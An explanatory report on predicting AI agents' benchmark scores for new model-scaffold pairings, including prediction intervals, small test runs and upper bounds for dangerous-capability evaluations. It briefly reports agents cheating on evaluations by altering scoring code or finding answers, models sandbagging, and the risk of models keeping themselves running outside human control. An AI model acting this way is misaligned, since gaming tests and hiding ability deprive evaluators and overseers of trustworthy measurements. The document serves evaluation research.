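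Shi and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.90 for new models and 0.85 for new scaffolds. At those thresholds, the score errors are almost equal, at 2.1 and 2.0 points, but the savings are 25.4% for new models and only 17.7% for new scaffolds. When the program declared a success, it was right 82.7% of the time with a new model and 69.0% with a new scaffold.

They suggest that a scaffold shapes when the agent reads files, makes edits and runs tests, and that most of this pattern stays the same when a new model runs in a familiar scaffold. This is plausible for a program that relies on the agent's behaviour, but new scaffolds are not harder to predict for every method. On ShellBench, where the prediction uses only final scores, results for a new model are much harder to predict than results for a new scaffold.

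### Hiding the tasks

In both versions of that test, the data still included other agents' runs on the same tasks. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) shows what can happen when the tasks are also new. Johnson and Abshire tested agents that operate an X-ray microscope. They ran 105 configurations on 53 tests, for a total of 1,949 runs. The configurations differed in the model, the number of agents and the use of a library of reference documents, among other settings.

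They then trained a model to predict whether a run would pass. Its AUC was about 0.78 when they held back whole configurations, but fell to 0.55, little better than guessing, when they held back whole tests.

The first result came largely from differences in difficulty between the tests. Simple instrument commands passed in almost every working configuration and long workflows failed in most, so the name of the test predicted the outcome best. A predictor can therefore do well with little information about configurations. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.85 from task difficulty alone, so a figure of 0.78 means little without a similar baseline.

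Johnson and Abshire also used the predictor to choose promising configurations, which they then ran. The best was a single agent with a heavily pruned document library, but a single agent with no library did about as well on the 53 tests. No ranking of configurations by pass rate carried over to new tests. The configurations differed clearly in cost, speed and the way they failed, and those with two agents exceeded their limits more often.

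The predictor still has some use. A laboratory that will run the same 53 tests on its next configuration can use 0.78, while one that wants to know how the agent will handle a new kind of experiment should use 0.55.

### Right choice, wrong score

A predictor can also be poor at estimating scores but still good at choosing between setups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising the work: a single agent, and four kinds of team in which the agents worked separately, debated with one another, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported. It tested 260 configurations, using up to nine models on six benchmarks.

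They fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the benchmark, and measures of how the team communicates. In cross-validation, with a fifth of the configurations held back at a time, the formula's R² was 0.373, meaning its squared errors were 37% smaller than those from always guessing the average. The typical error was only about 21% smaller, since √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79.

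A formula with only four fitted numbers, based on the model's capability, the tools and the number of agents, had an R² of 0.360. The full formula, with 20 fitted numbers, had an R² of 0.373. That gain of 0.013 is too small to count as an improvement, because the full formula's R² varied between the held-back groups with a standard deviation of 0.170.

The full formula picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-back configurations. A formula using only the model's capability was right 54% of the time, and random choice would be right 20%.

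Both results can hold because they depend on different errors. Here is an invented case:

| | Single agent | Separate | Debate | Coordinator | Debate and coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 50% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Predicted score | 25% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 35% |

Every prediction is 25 points too low, which would greatly lower R², but the formula still picks the coordinator. An error that affects all five arrangements equally, such as misjudging a benchmark's difficulty, cancels out when the evaluator compares them.

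The 87% figure applies only when the evaluator has already run the single agent, one of the five arrangements, because the formula needs its score. The check also left other results from the same benchmarks in the data, and Kim and colleagues describe predicting absolute scores on a wholly hidden benchmark as a challenge for their formula. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, which gives each score a margin of about 20 points either way, so it is often unclear which arrangement was best. The percentage of correct choices also counts a wrong choice that barely lowers the score the same as one that lowers it a lot, so an evaluator should also report how many points the wrong choices lost.

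Their last test comes closest to a split by date. They predicted the scores of newer frontier models on one web-research benchmark and missed by 7.7 points on average. That error is fairly large, since single agents in the main experiment averaged 32% on that benchmark. One benchmark is also not enough to tell how well the formula would predict scores on others.

### What to measure

The most useful figure is the average error in percentage points, compared with the error of the simplest method, such as predicting each model's own average, on the same held-back results. For single tasks, the simplest method is to predict the task's average pass rate for every agent.

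The direction of the errors also matters, because an evaluator who knows that a method errs in one direction can correct for part of the error. In one test, Shi and colleagues allowed their program to stop runs only as failures. Every wrong stop turned a success into a failure, so the scores could not be too high. They were too low by an average of 2.0 points for new models and 0.9 points for new scaffolds.

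If a method gives probabilities, the evaluator should check its *calibration*, which is whether events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, at least 90% of the runs that the program declared successes should have succeeded, but only 82.7% did for new models and 77.0% for new scaffolds. This is probably partly because the program checks after every step, so it has many chances to cross the threshold by mistake. Its predictions of failure were much better calibrated, with 89.4% correct for new models and 93.3% for new scaffolds. Combining both kinds of prediction into one accuracy figure would have hidden the problem, because the program declared far more failures than successes.

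The evaluator should list the worst error on its own line in the results and say which configuration produced it, because a large error on a configuration like the customer's is more worrying than one on a very different agent.

Some error is unavoidable because the hidden score is noisy. Liu and Han's three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did not all give the same score, so no single prediction could have matched all three. On ShellBench, each score averages three attempts, so a typical standard deviation of 2.0 points between attempts becomes 2.0/√3, or about 1.2, for the score. Even exact predictions of every configuration's true pass rate would miss the measured scores by about 0.9 points on average. The additive model misses by 3.4 points, well above that minimum, so a better method could reduce the error. In OpenClaw, there is much less room for improvement because predictions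 based on the models' own averages miss by only 1.7 points.

A prediction can also be right about the total score but wrong about many individual tasks. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 of 47 game-development tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex. It completed ten tasks in both scaffolds, eight only in Claude Code and eight only in Codex. A prediction that changing the scaffold would make no difference would have been right about the score but wrong about 16 tasks. Some of those 16 results would probably have changed in a rerun with the same scaffold. Errors about individual tasks matter much more to a customer who needs particular tasks done than to one who cares about the total.

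Once an evaluator uses held-out errors to choose a method, those errors tend to understate how far off the method will be on new results. If someone tries ten formulas and reports the lowest error, that error is low partly by luck. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of results for the final check. If there are too few results for that, the evaluator can at least choose the formula before looking at the errors.

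### Turning errors into an interval

An average error doesn't tell a customer how far off a particular prediction might be. A method called *conformal prediction* turns held-out errors into an interval, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other shape. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Hide each of the n known results in turn, predict it, and record the size of the error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
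3. Calculate 0.9 × (n + 1) and round up to a whole number, k.
4. Add and subtract the kth smallest error from the new prediction.

The ShellBench table has 55 scores, so k is 0.9 × 56 = 50.4, rounded up to 51. The 51st smallest of 55 errors is the fifth largest. The additive model's five largest errors are 11.1, 10.2, 8.8, 8.0 and 7.8 points, so the interval is the prediction plus or minus 7.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes is the only pairing that Koc and colleagues did not run. Its predicted score is 40.2%, so its interval is 32.4% to 48.0%.

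If the new error comes from the same source as the 55 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 56 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 51 in 56 chance, or 91%, of being no larger than the 51st smallest old error. The 90% is only approximate here because the strict argument requires a prediction formula fitted to separate data, and because errors that share a model or a scaffold are not independent.

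The interval is too wide to establish which of the three leading models on ShellBench would do best in an untested pairing, because their averages are within 1.1 points of one another.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all the pairings. The interval of 7.8 points contains 43 of the 44 scores from OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes and Codex, but only 8 of the 11 from Claude Code, so for a customer who uses Claude Code it is closer to a 73% interval.

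### Intervals for a new scaffold

Those errors apply to a new pairing of a tested model and a tested scaffold. For a new scaffold, the evaluator has to hide all the scores from one scaffold and build the interval from the other four. The table shows the results for each ShellBench scaffold, using the model's average on other scaffolds as the prediction. The half-width is the 41st smallest of the 44 errors.

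| Hidden scaffold | Mean error (points) | 90% interval (points) | Scores inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 1.7 | ±9.5 | 11 of 11 |
| Codex | 2.7 | ±8.7 | 11 of 11 |
| Pi | 2.8 | ±7.5 | 10 of 11 |
| Hermes | 2.8 | ±8.7 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Code | 5.5 | ±5.6 | 7 of 11 |

In total, 50 of the 55 scores (91%) fall inside the interval. But the interval is narrowest for Claude Code, where it needs to be widest, because Claude Code produces most of the large errors and hiding it removes them from the calculation. An evaluator who had tested only the other four scaffolds could not have told from their scores that GPT-6.1 Sol would miss its predicted score in Claude Code by 10 points and Muse Wonder Full by almost 12.

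The number of scaffolds is the main limit on coverage. With n held-out results, the widest interval the method can give uses the largest error and has coverage of n/(n + 1). Eight results allow 8/9, or 89%, nine allow 90%, and a 95% interval needs 19. For a claim about new scaffolds, the 11 scores from one scaffold are closer to one result than to 11, because anything unusual about that scaffold can affect them all.

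By that count, ShellBench has five results. The largest mean error is 5.5 points, so there is about a 5 in 6 (83%) chance that the mean error for a sixth scaffold of the same kind will be no larger. To make the same statement with 90% confidence, an evaluator would need at least nine scaffolds, which is more than any complete table of agent scores described so far includes.

### When the new scaffold is not like the old ones

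All of these intervals rely on the assumption that the new configuration could just as well have been one of the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. This is reasonable for another general-purpose scaffold of the same period, but it fails for a scaffold outside the applicability domain, such as one designed to do something that none of the tested scaffolds does, because the old errors include no example of that change. Collecting more scores from the old scaffolds would make the interval more precise but would not solve this problem.

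In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), researchers used an automated method, Meta-Harness, to improve a scaffold called GenericAgent with feedback from coding tasks. The pass rate rose with all three models they tried, but they warn against treating the gains as a fair comparison with other scaffolds because the feedback came from the same tasks they used for the final scores. A prediction interval based on scaffolds that people wrote without such feedback would have covered this kind of gain only by luck.

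Choosing the best of several scaffolds also breaks the assumption, even when each one is ordinary, and this is harder to notice. Suppose a 90% interval is correct and 5% of scaffolds score above its upper end. If a user tries ten scaffolds and keeps the best, the chance that it scores above the interval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the ten results are independent.

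## Testing the new configuration on a few tasks

Running part of a benchmark in the new configuration gives direct evidence of how the model, scaffold and tools work together, and it costs much less than a full evaluation. According to figures that Shi and colleagues collected, one pass of a frontier model through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 in June 2026, so 100 of those tasks would cost roughly $140 to $190. A test of that size gives only a rough score, but the evaluator can combine it with the prediction.

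### Combining the prediction with new runs

The additive model predicted that GPT-6 Astra would score 62.6% in Claude Code on ShellBench. Its root-mean-square error on held-out ShellBench scores was 4.2 points. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 independent attempts in Claude Code and 55 succeed. The standard error of that 55% success rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 points.

The usual way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error:

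combined estimate = (62.6/4.2² + 55/5²) / (1/4.2² + 1/5²) = 59.5%

combined error = 1 / √(1/4.2² + 1/5²) = 3.2 points.

The combined estimate is closer to the prediction than to the test result because the prediction has the smaller error. To find out how many attempts the prediction was worth, the evaluator can calculate how many it would take to reach the same error of 4.2 points at a pass rate of 59.5%:

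n = 0.595 × 0.405 / 0.042² ≈ 137.

Nobody has to run those 137 attempts, but the number is only as reliable as the 4.2-point error estimate behind it. Astra scored 55.4% in Claude Code, so the test alone would have been closer than the combination. The 6.1-point spread among the predictions from the ten other models was some indication that the error could be larger than 4.2 points. Using 6.1 as the error makes the prediction worth about 65 attempts and lowers the combined estimate to 58.1%. For a configuration outside the applicability domain, the evaluator should report the test result alone.

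### Repeating the same tasks

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks also make 100 attempts, but they contain less information, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. A ρ of 0 means that two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and a ρ of 1 means that they always have the same outcome.

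*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. With a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 100 attempts count as only 33. Their standard error rises from 5 points to 8.6, and the combined estimate moves back up to 61.1%. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that intervals that ignored the repetition were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

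Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating them. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks have a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10 tasks. Once the test includes every task in the benchmark, the choice of tasks no longer adds error to the benchmark score. Running each of ShellBench's 100 tasks once would leave only rerun noise, which is about 3.5 points at a ρ of 0.5.

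### Choosing each task from the results so far

An evaluator who can afford only 10 or 20 tasks may do better by choosing them one at a time. A task that the agent will almost certainly pass reveals little about its ability, and neither does one that it will almost certainly fail. Ge and colleagues start with the ability that their item-response model predicts for the new pairing, and choose the task with the highest value of

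p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance and 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. After each result, they re-estimate the ability and choose again.

For example, suppose the predicted ability is 0 with a standard error of 1. The first task should have a difficulty near 0. If the agent passes, the estimate rises to 0.40, so the next task should have a difficulty near that. If the agent fails the second task, the estimate falls to 0.07.

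On SWE-bench Verified, the method's head start of about ten tasks over random selection had disappeared by about 40 tasks, because by then the results outweighed the starting estimate.

Without a good starting estimate, choosing tasks this way can be worse than choosing them at random. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared the two methods on 287 evaluation runs of a data-analysis agent, using a benchmark of 519 questions. Its adaptive test always started from an ability estimate of 0. The table shows how far, on average, each method's estimate was from the full pass rate.

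| Questions run | Random (points) | Adaptive (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The starting point may not be the only cause. A version that gave each run several abilities instead of one did better than random selection at every size. The two studies also measured error differently. Ge and colleagues measured it against the ability that the same kind of formula assigns after all the tasks, which hides any failure of the formula itself. By contrast, She and Lin compared their estimates with the actual pass rate, which is what a customer usually wants to know.

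Reporting the pass rate on adaptively chosen tasks as the agent's score would be misleading. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 60 tasks in a 100-task benchmark, a 50% chance on each of 30 and a 5% chance on each of 10. Its expected score is 72.5%. An adaptive test would choose from the 30 tasks with a 50% chance, so the agent would pass about half of them, whatever its chances on the other 70. A better agent would also pass about half, because the test would give it harder tasks.

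To estimate the score, the evaluator adds the passes observed to the predicted chances on all the tasks not run. If the agent passes 10 of 20 middle tasks, the estimate is

(10 + 10 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = 72.5%.

### Tasks that expose a failed prediction

That estimate takes 57 of its 72.5 points from easy tasks that the agent never attempted. If the new scaffold breaks some of them, an adaptive test is unlikely to detect this, because it avoids tasks whose outcome seems certain. It may also choose tasks that are too similar. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) warns that selecting tasks purely for information tends to pick very hard, similar ones and makes score estimates worse.

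Predicting a full benchmark score from a few tasks is less accurate when the scaffold is new. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results on a subset of tasks to predict full scores on up to eight benchmarks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 when he held out one agent at a time and 0.65 when he held out a whole scaffold. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. For ranking agents, Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, but he advises against this method for estimating absolute scores.

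An evaluator who needs a score should therefore run two sets of tasks: a random sample to estimate the pass rate, and a smaller diagnostic set to look for trouble. The diagnostic results should stay out of the average, since the evaluator chose those tasks for being unusual. Four kinds are useful:

- **Long tasks.** These are the most likely to fill the context window or reach a limit, and small faults accumulate in them. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, the agent completes 98% of 20-step tasks and 82% of 200-step tasks. Doubling the error rate costs 2 points on the short tasks and 15 on the long ones.
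- **Tasks that need two tools together.** An agent may use a search engine and a code interpreter well separately but fail to pass a file from one to the other. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, note that small mistakes spread in work across several applications, because each one uses what the last one produced.
- **Tasks that a new tool should unlock.** Suppose the agent almost never passes certain tasks without the tool, and the evaluator expects a 70% pass rate with it. The chance of five failures in a row would be 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, so that result would suggest that the tool isn't working or the model isn't using it.
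- **Familiar easy tasks.** If the agent should pass each of ten tasks 95% of the time, three or more failures would occur by chance only 1.2% of the time.

### What to check when the prediction and the test disagree

A surprising result may come from an interaction between the model and the scaffold, but simpler faults can produce similar results. The evaluator should rule those out first, starting with the ones that are quickest to check for.

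**1. Integration faults.** The first check is whether every tool responds, the model receives complete replies and the scaffold can read the model's requests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10%. If the agent fails a task on every one of many attempts, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating this as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable.

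**2. Scoring faults.** The agent may have done the task in a way that the grader does not accept. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena.

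Errors at that rate could explain most of the gap in the Astra example. Correcting them would turn about 5 of the 45 failures into passes and remove another 2, raising the pass rate from 55% to about 61%. But if the grader made the same mistakes on the older scaffolds, the prediction would be too low as well, so only faults that affect the new scaffold differently can explain the disagreement.

**3. Exhausted budgets.** The evaluator should count the runs that ended at a token, step or time limit and check whether they were still making progress. Rerunning those tasks with a higher limit shows how much the limit lowered the score, but the original failures still count if the customer will use the same limit.

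**4. Cheating** usually makes the score too high. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to security challenges in online blogs, read a project's future code in its version history, or altered the code that scored them. The scaffold can also be responsible. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after finishing the evaluation that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark had some of the benchmark's examples in its prompt.

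Finding cheating means reading transcripts, which takes longer than counting errors. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a single transcript can be dozens of pages long. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, has used AI tools to search transcripts for cheating in its evaluations.

**5. A real interaction.** If none of these faults explains the result, the model and scaffold may really work together better or worse than their separate records suggest. The evaluator should still look for a mechanism and test it. For example, if runs get stuck on commands that never finish, adding a time limit should remove most of the shortfall.

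The evaluator should apply the same checks to successes and failures. Checking only failures can raise the score but not lower it, and looking for faults only after a disappointing result will make the final estimates too high on average. METR's rescoring of answers with stray line breaks began with tasks on which the products had done badly. That is a sensible way to find a fault, but any correction should apply to every run with the same problem.

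### A rule for running the full evaluation

Some disagreement between the prediction and the test is normal. If the prediction has an error of 4.2 points and the test one of 5, their difference has a standard error of √(4.2² + 5²), or 6.5 points. A simple rule, written down before the test, is to run the full evaluation if the difference is more than twice that (13.1 points) and the checks find no fault that explains it. In the Astra example the difference is 7.6 points, so the evaluator would keep the combined estimate of 59.5%.

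If both errors follow a bell curve, a difference of more than 13.1 points will occur by chance 4.6% of the time. The real errors on ShellBench may not follow that curve, but adding the random error of a 100-attempt test to each of the 55 held-out errors gives almost the same false-alarm rate, 4.7%.

If the test used five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the same rule would give a false alarm 17% of the time, because the test's true standard error would be 8.6 points. The threshold should then be 19.1 points.

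With 100 independent attempts, the rule catches large misses but often lets moderate ones through:

| True score differs from prediction by | Chance of exceeding 13.1 points |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 27% |
| 20 points | 92% |
| 30 points | Over 99% |

Making 400 attempts would lower the threshold to 9.8 points and raise the chance of catching a 10-point miss to 54%. A customer who cares about a 10-point miss would need either to run a larger test or to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

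The diagnostic tasks can provide a second trigger for a full evaluation, such as three or more failures on the ten easy tasks. Together, the two triggers would give a false alarm at most 5.8% of the time. If either one leads to a full evaluation, the evaluator should stop averaging in the prediction, because the result has cast doubt on the prediction's stated error.

An evaluator who applies the 13.1-point rule to 20 new configurations has a 61% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Checking the difference after every few tasks and stopping as soon as it crosses the 13.1-point threshold also makes false alarms more likely, so the evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance.

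Nobody seems to have measured how well such a rule works on real agents. She and Lin leave testing for false alarms and missed failures to future work. They advise recalibrating after any material change to the model, prompts, tools or execution system, and running the full benchmark periodically even when nothing looks wrong. An evaluator could also use those periodic runs to measure how often the rule is right.

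## Using estimates when a dangerous capability is in question

Developers and governments test models for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A low score can support an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. This argument depends on an upper limit to the model's abilities, so it has to hold for every configuration someone could realistically build.

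A method's average error is a useful guide for a customer with one scaffold in mind, because overestimates and underestimates matter about equally. But someone who wants to misuse a model can try many scaffolds and keep the best, and so can a company that builds a product on the model a year later. Evaluators therefore need to know how far the best configuration could exceed the estimate, which they can't learn from an average error or a prediction interval for one new scaffold.

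### The best of many scaffolds

Suppose a model averages 30% on a test of a dangerous skill over a large population of scaffolds, and its scores in individual scaffolds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best of ten randomly chosen scaffolds is 30 + 1.54 × 3 = 34.6%.

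The best of ten scaffolds will exceed that figure nearly half the time, so it is not a safe limit either. The table also gives the lead that the best scaffold exceeds only 5% of the time.

| Scaffolds tried | Average lead of the best (points) | Lead exceeded 5% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 9.2 |

The lead grows slowly. If the bell curve were right, a 10-point margin would be enough 98% of the time against someone who tried 50 scaffolds.

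Scaffold effects have a long tail. Most differences on coding tasks are a few points, but with a different scaffold Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench and GPT-6 Astra gained up to 80 on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose one scaffold in ten removes some obstacle and adds 30 points. An evaluator who tries two scaffolds has a 19% chance of finding one that does, and a misuser who tries ten has a 65% chance. The evaluator usually couldn't infer the larger gain from the two scores, so reading the logs for obstacles is more useful than estimating the standard deviation more precisely.

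Misusers also have to find the best scaffold, and noise in test scores makes this harder. If they test each of ten scaffolds on about 130 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. If the scaffolds' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the scaffold with the highest measured score will appear to beat the average by about 7.7 points, but its true lead will average only 2.8. An evaluator who reports the highest of ten measured scores overstates that scaffold's performance in the same way, although this error makes an upper-limit claim more cautious.

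A misuser can use different scaffolds for different tasks. In *ReCreate*, five scaffolds together solved a quarter more problems than the best one did alone.

### What 60 failures prove

Suppose an agent fails all of 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

The evaluator can be 95% confident that this configuration succeeds less than about 5% of the time. When all n trials fail, this upper bound is roughly 3/n. The result doesn't measure how often the same model would succeed in another scaffold.

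A limit of 5% may not be low enough. At a success rate of 4.9%, another 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. How much this matters depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker looking for a flaw in a copy of some software can try again as often as the budget allows, but one whose first failure alerts the victim may get only one chance.

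The 60 attempts also have to be independent. Five attempts at each of 12 tasks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, count as only 20 independent attempts, so the limit rises to 14%.

An evaluator could instead make six attempts in each of ten scaffolds. If all 60 fail, the average success rate over the ten scaffolds is below 4.9%, with the same confidence as before. But the upper limit on the success rate in any one scaffold is 39%, because even an agent that often succeeds can fail six times in a row. Spreading the attempts makes the test more likely to include a strong scaffold, but with fewer attempts in each, the evaluator is less likely to recognise it.

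*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, recommends tests that can register gradual improvement, for example by dividing a task into milestones. An agent that often reaches the fourth of five milestones is much closer to success than one that never reaches the first, although both score zero on a pass-or-fail test. An evaluator could make a few attempts in each scaffold to find the one where the agent gets furthest, then make most of the attempts in that one. The final limit should be calculated only from these later attempts, and it would still apply only to that scaffold.

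### The elicitation gap

If an agent completes a task without cheating, the model can do that task in at least one configuration. A failure may only reflect the configuration. Apart from luck and scoring errors, a test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The distance from that bound to the true limit is the *elicitation gap*:

elicitation gap = best score within someone's reach − best score in the tests.

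The gap depends on who that someone is, because a government laboratory can build configurations that an amateur cannot.

Two features of the model itself can make its test score understate what it can do. Developers may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, in which case its score could rise once somebody finds a way around the refusals. The model may also *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can. Testing it on more tasks or scaffolds won't reveal its full ability if it holds back in all of them.

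Small losses in performance can compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which nine aspects of a test, such as the tools and the prompt, each preserve 90% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent, about 39% (0.9⁹) remains. In practice they are not independent, because one improvement can make up for the lack of another.

Published failures are often poor evidence of an upper limit for the same reason. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present their conclusions as about "AI" in general. The audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change with better elicitation, because nobody reran the experiments.

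Early estimates expressed the gap as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In a 2023 survey, Tom Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training compute would bring the same improvement as a new prompt, tool or scaffold. The AI Security Institute cites research that puts the gains as equivalent to a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. These figures are useful as history, but they come from different techniques on different tasks and can't be converted into a percentage-point margin for a current agent.

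In more recent comparisons of scaffolds, gains range from undetectable to tens of points. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary tasks such as coding and web research, so gains on dangerous tasks could be larger or smaller.

### An upper limit in practice

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how evaluators can argue for an upper limit on a model's capabilities. METR asked whether this model, or OpenAI's models over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running outside human control.

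Its measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for reasons why that might be too low:

- **Scaffolds.** Codex and a simple scaffold that shortened its own history both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. In Codex, the time horizon was less than an hour, although the tasks were not exactly the same.
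- **Token budget.** The agent could use 32 million tokens per attempt, but gained little beyond 5 million.
- **Faulty tasks.** Leaving out seven tasks that appeared to be broken or unclear raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- **Cheating.** Counting successful cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.

The Codex result shows the risk of testing a model only in its maker's own product. Testing only in Codex would have given a time horizon less than half as long as the same model achieved elsewhere.

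To claim an upper limit on a model's capability, evaluators also need a test on which a stronger agent could have scored higher. To check this, METR combined the best result that any agent achieved on each task. This hypothetical agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not near the top of the scale.

METR could not test scaffolds it did not know about. OpenAI said it had shared with METR any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the report.

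Finally, METR projected how the time horizons of OpenAI's models would grow and took a high estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It argued that even models with a 20-hour time horizon would probably not pose either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real conditions than on benchmarks.

Twenty hours is more than seven times the measured value, but most of that margin was to allow for better models. If a new scaffold had doubled every model's time horizon, the projection would have risen to almost 27 hours, and METR would have needed a new argument. A margin can cover both a better model and a better scaffold only if it is large enough for the two combined.

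### What regulators and developers require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed official text on this subject. Signing it is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

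Developers who sign agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and reduces the risk of sandbagging. Their tests must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers existing products that use similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out the same use for its own model.

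Evaluation teams must have access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, which reduces refusals. They also need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs that lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

Even after such a test, developers must leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other uncertainties. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but contains no number or formula for it.

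Another provision lets developers extrapolate from one model to another. They may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, and skip the independent external evaluation, if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, they foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and they know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The benchmark comparison is the weak point because two models' ranking can depend on the scaffold, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. Developers using this provision should compare the models in several scaffolds.

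The AI Security Institute's protocol has more practical detail about elicitation. The institute's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and record both successful and unsuccessful techniques. They also guard against data leakage, because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks can score well without bringing out a general ability. The institute distinguishes misusers by their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. It also thinks elicitation may help forecast what later models will do.

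Shah and colleagues describe elicitation as finding the score that represents a model's full capabilities for a given amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computing during use. They warn that a developer's failure to cause harm with a model does not prove that others would fail, because a bad actor may put in much more effort.

A developer can create a *safety buffer* by setting a warning threshold below the dangerous capability level, which leaves time to prepare protections before a model reaches that level. Some developers measure the buffer in months, and Anthropic has used "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods. Developers need these buffers because they cannot run evaluations constantly while a model is improving. A new scaffold can use up part of the buffer by making a model more capable without further training.

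Written policies leave much of this open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes capability thresholds, the median was 17%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that area would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolds can make new protections necessary even if the model has not changed. Their scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

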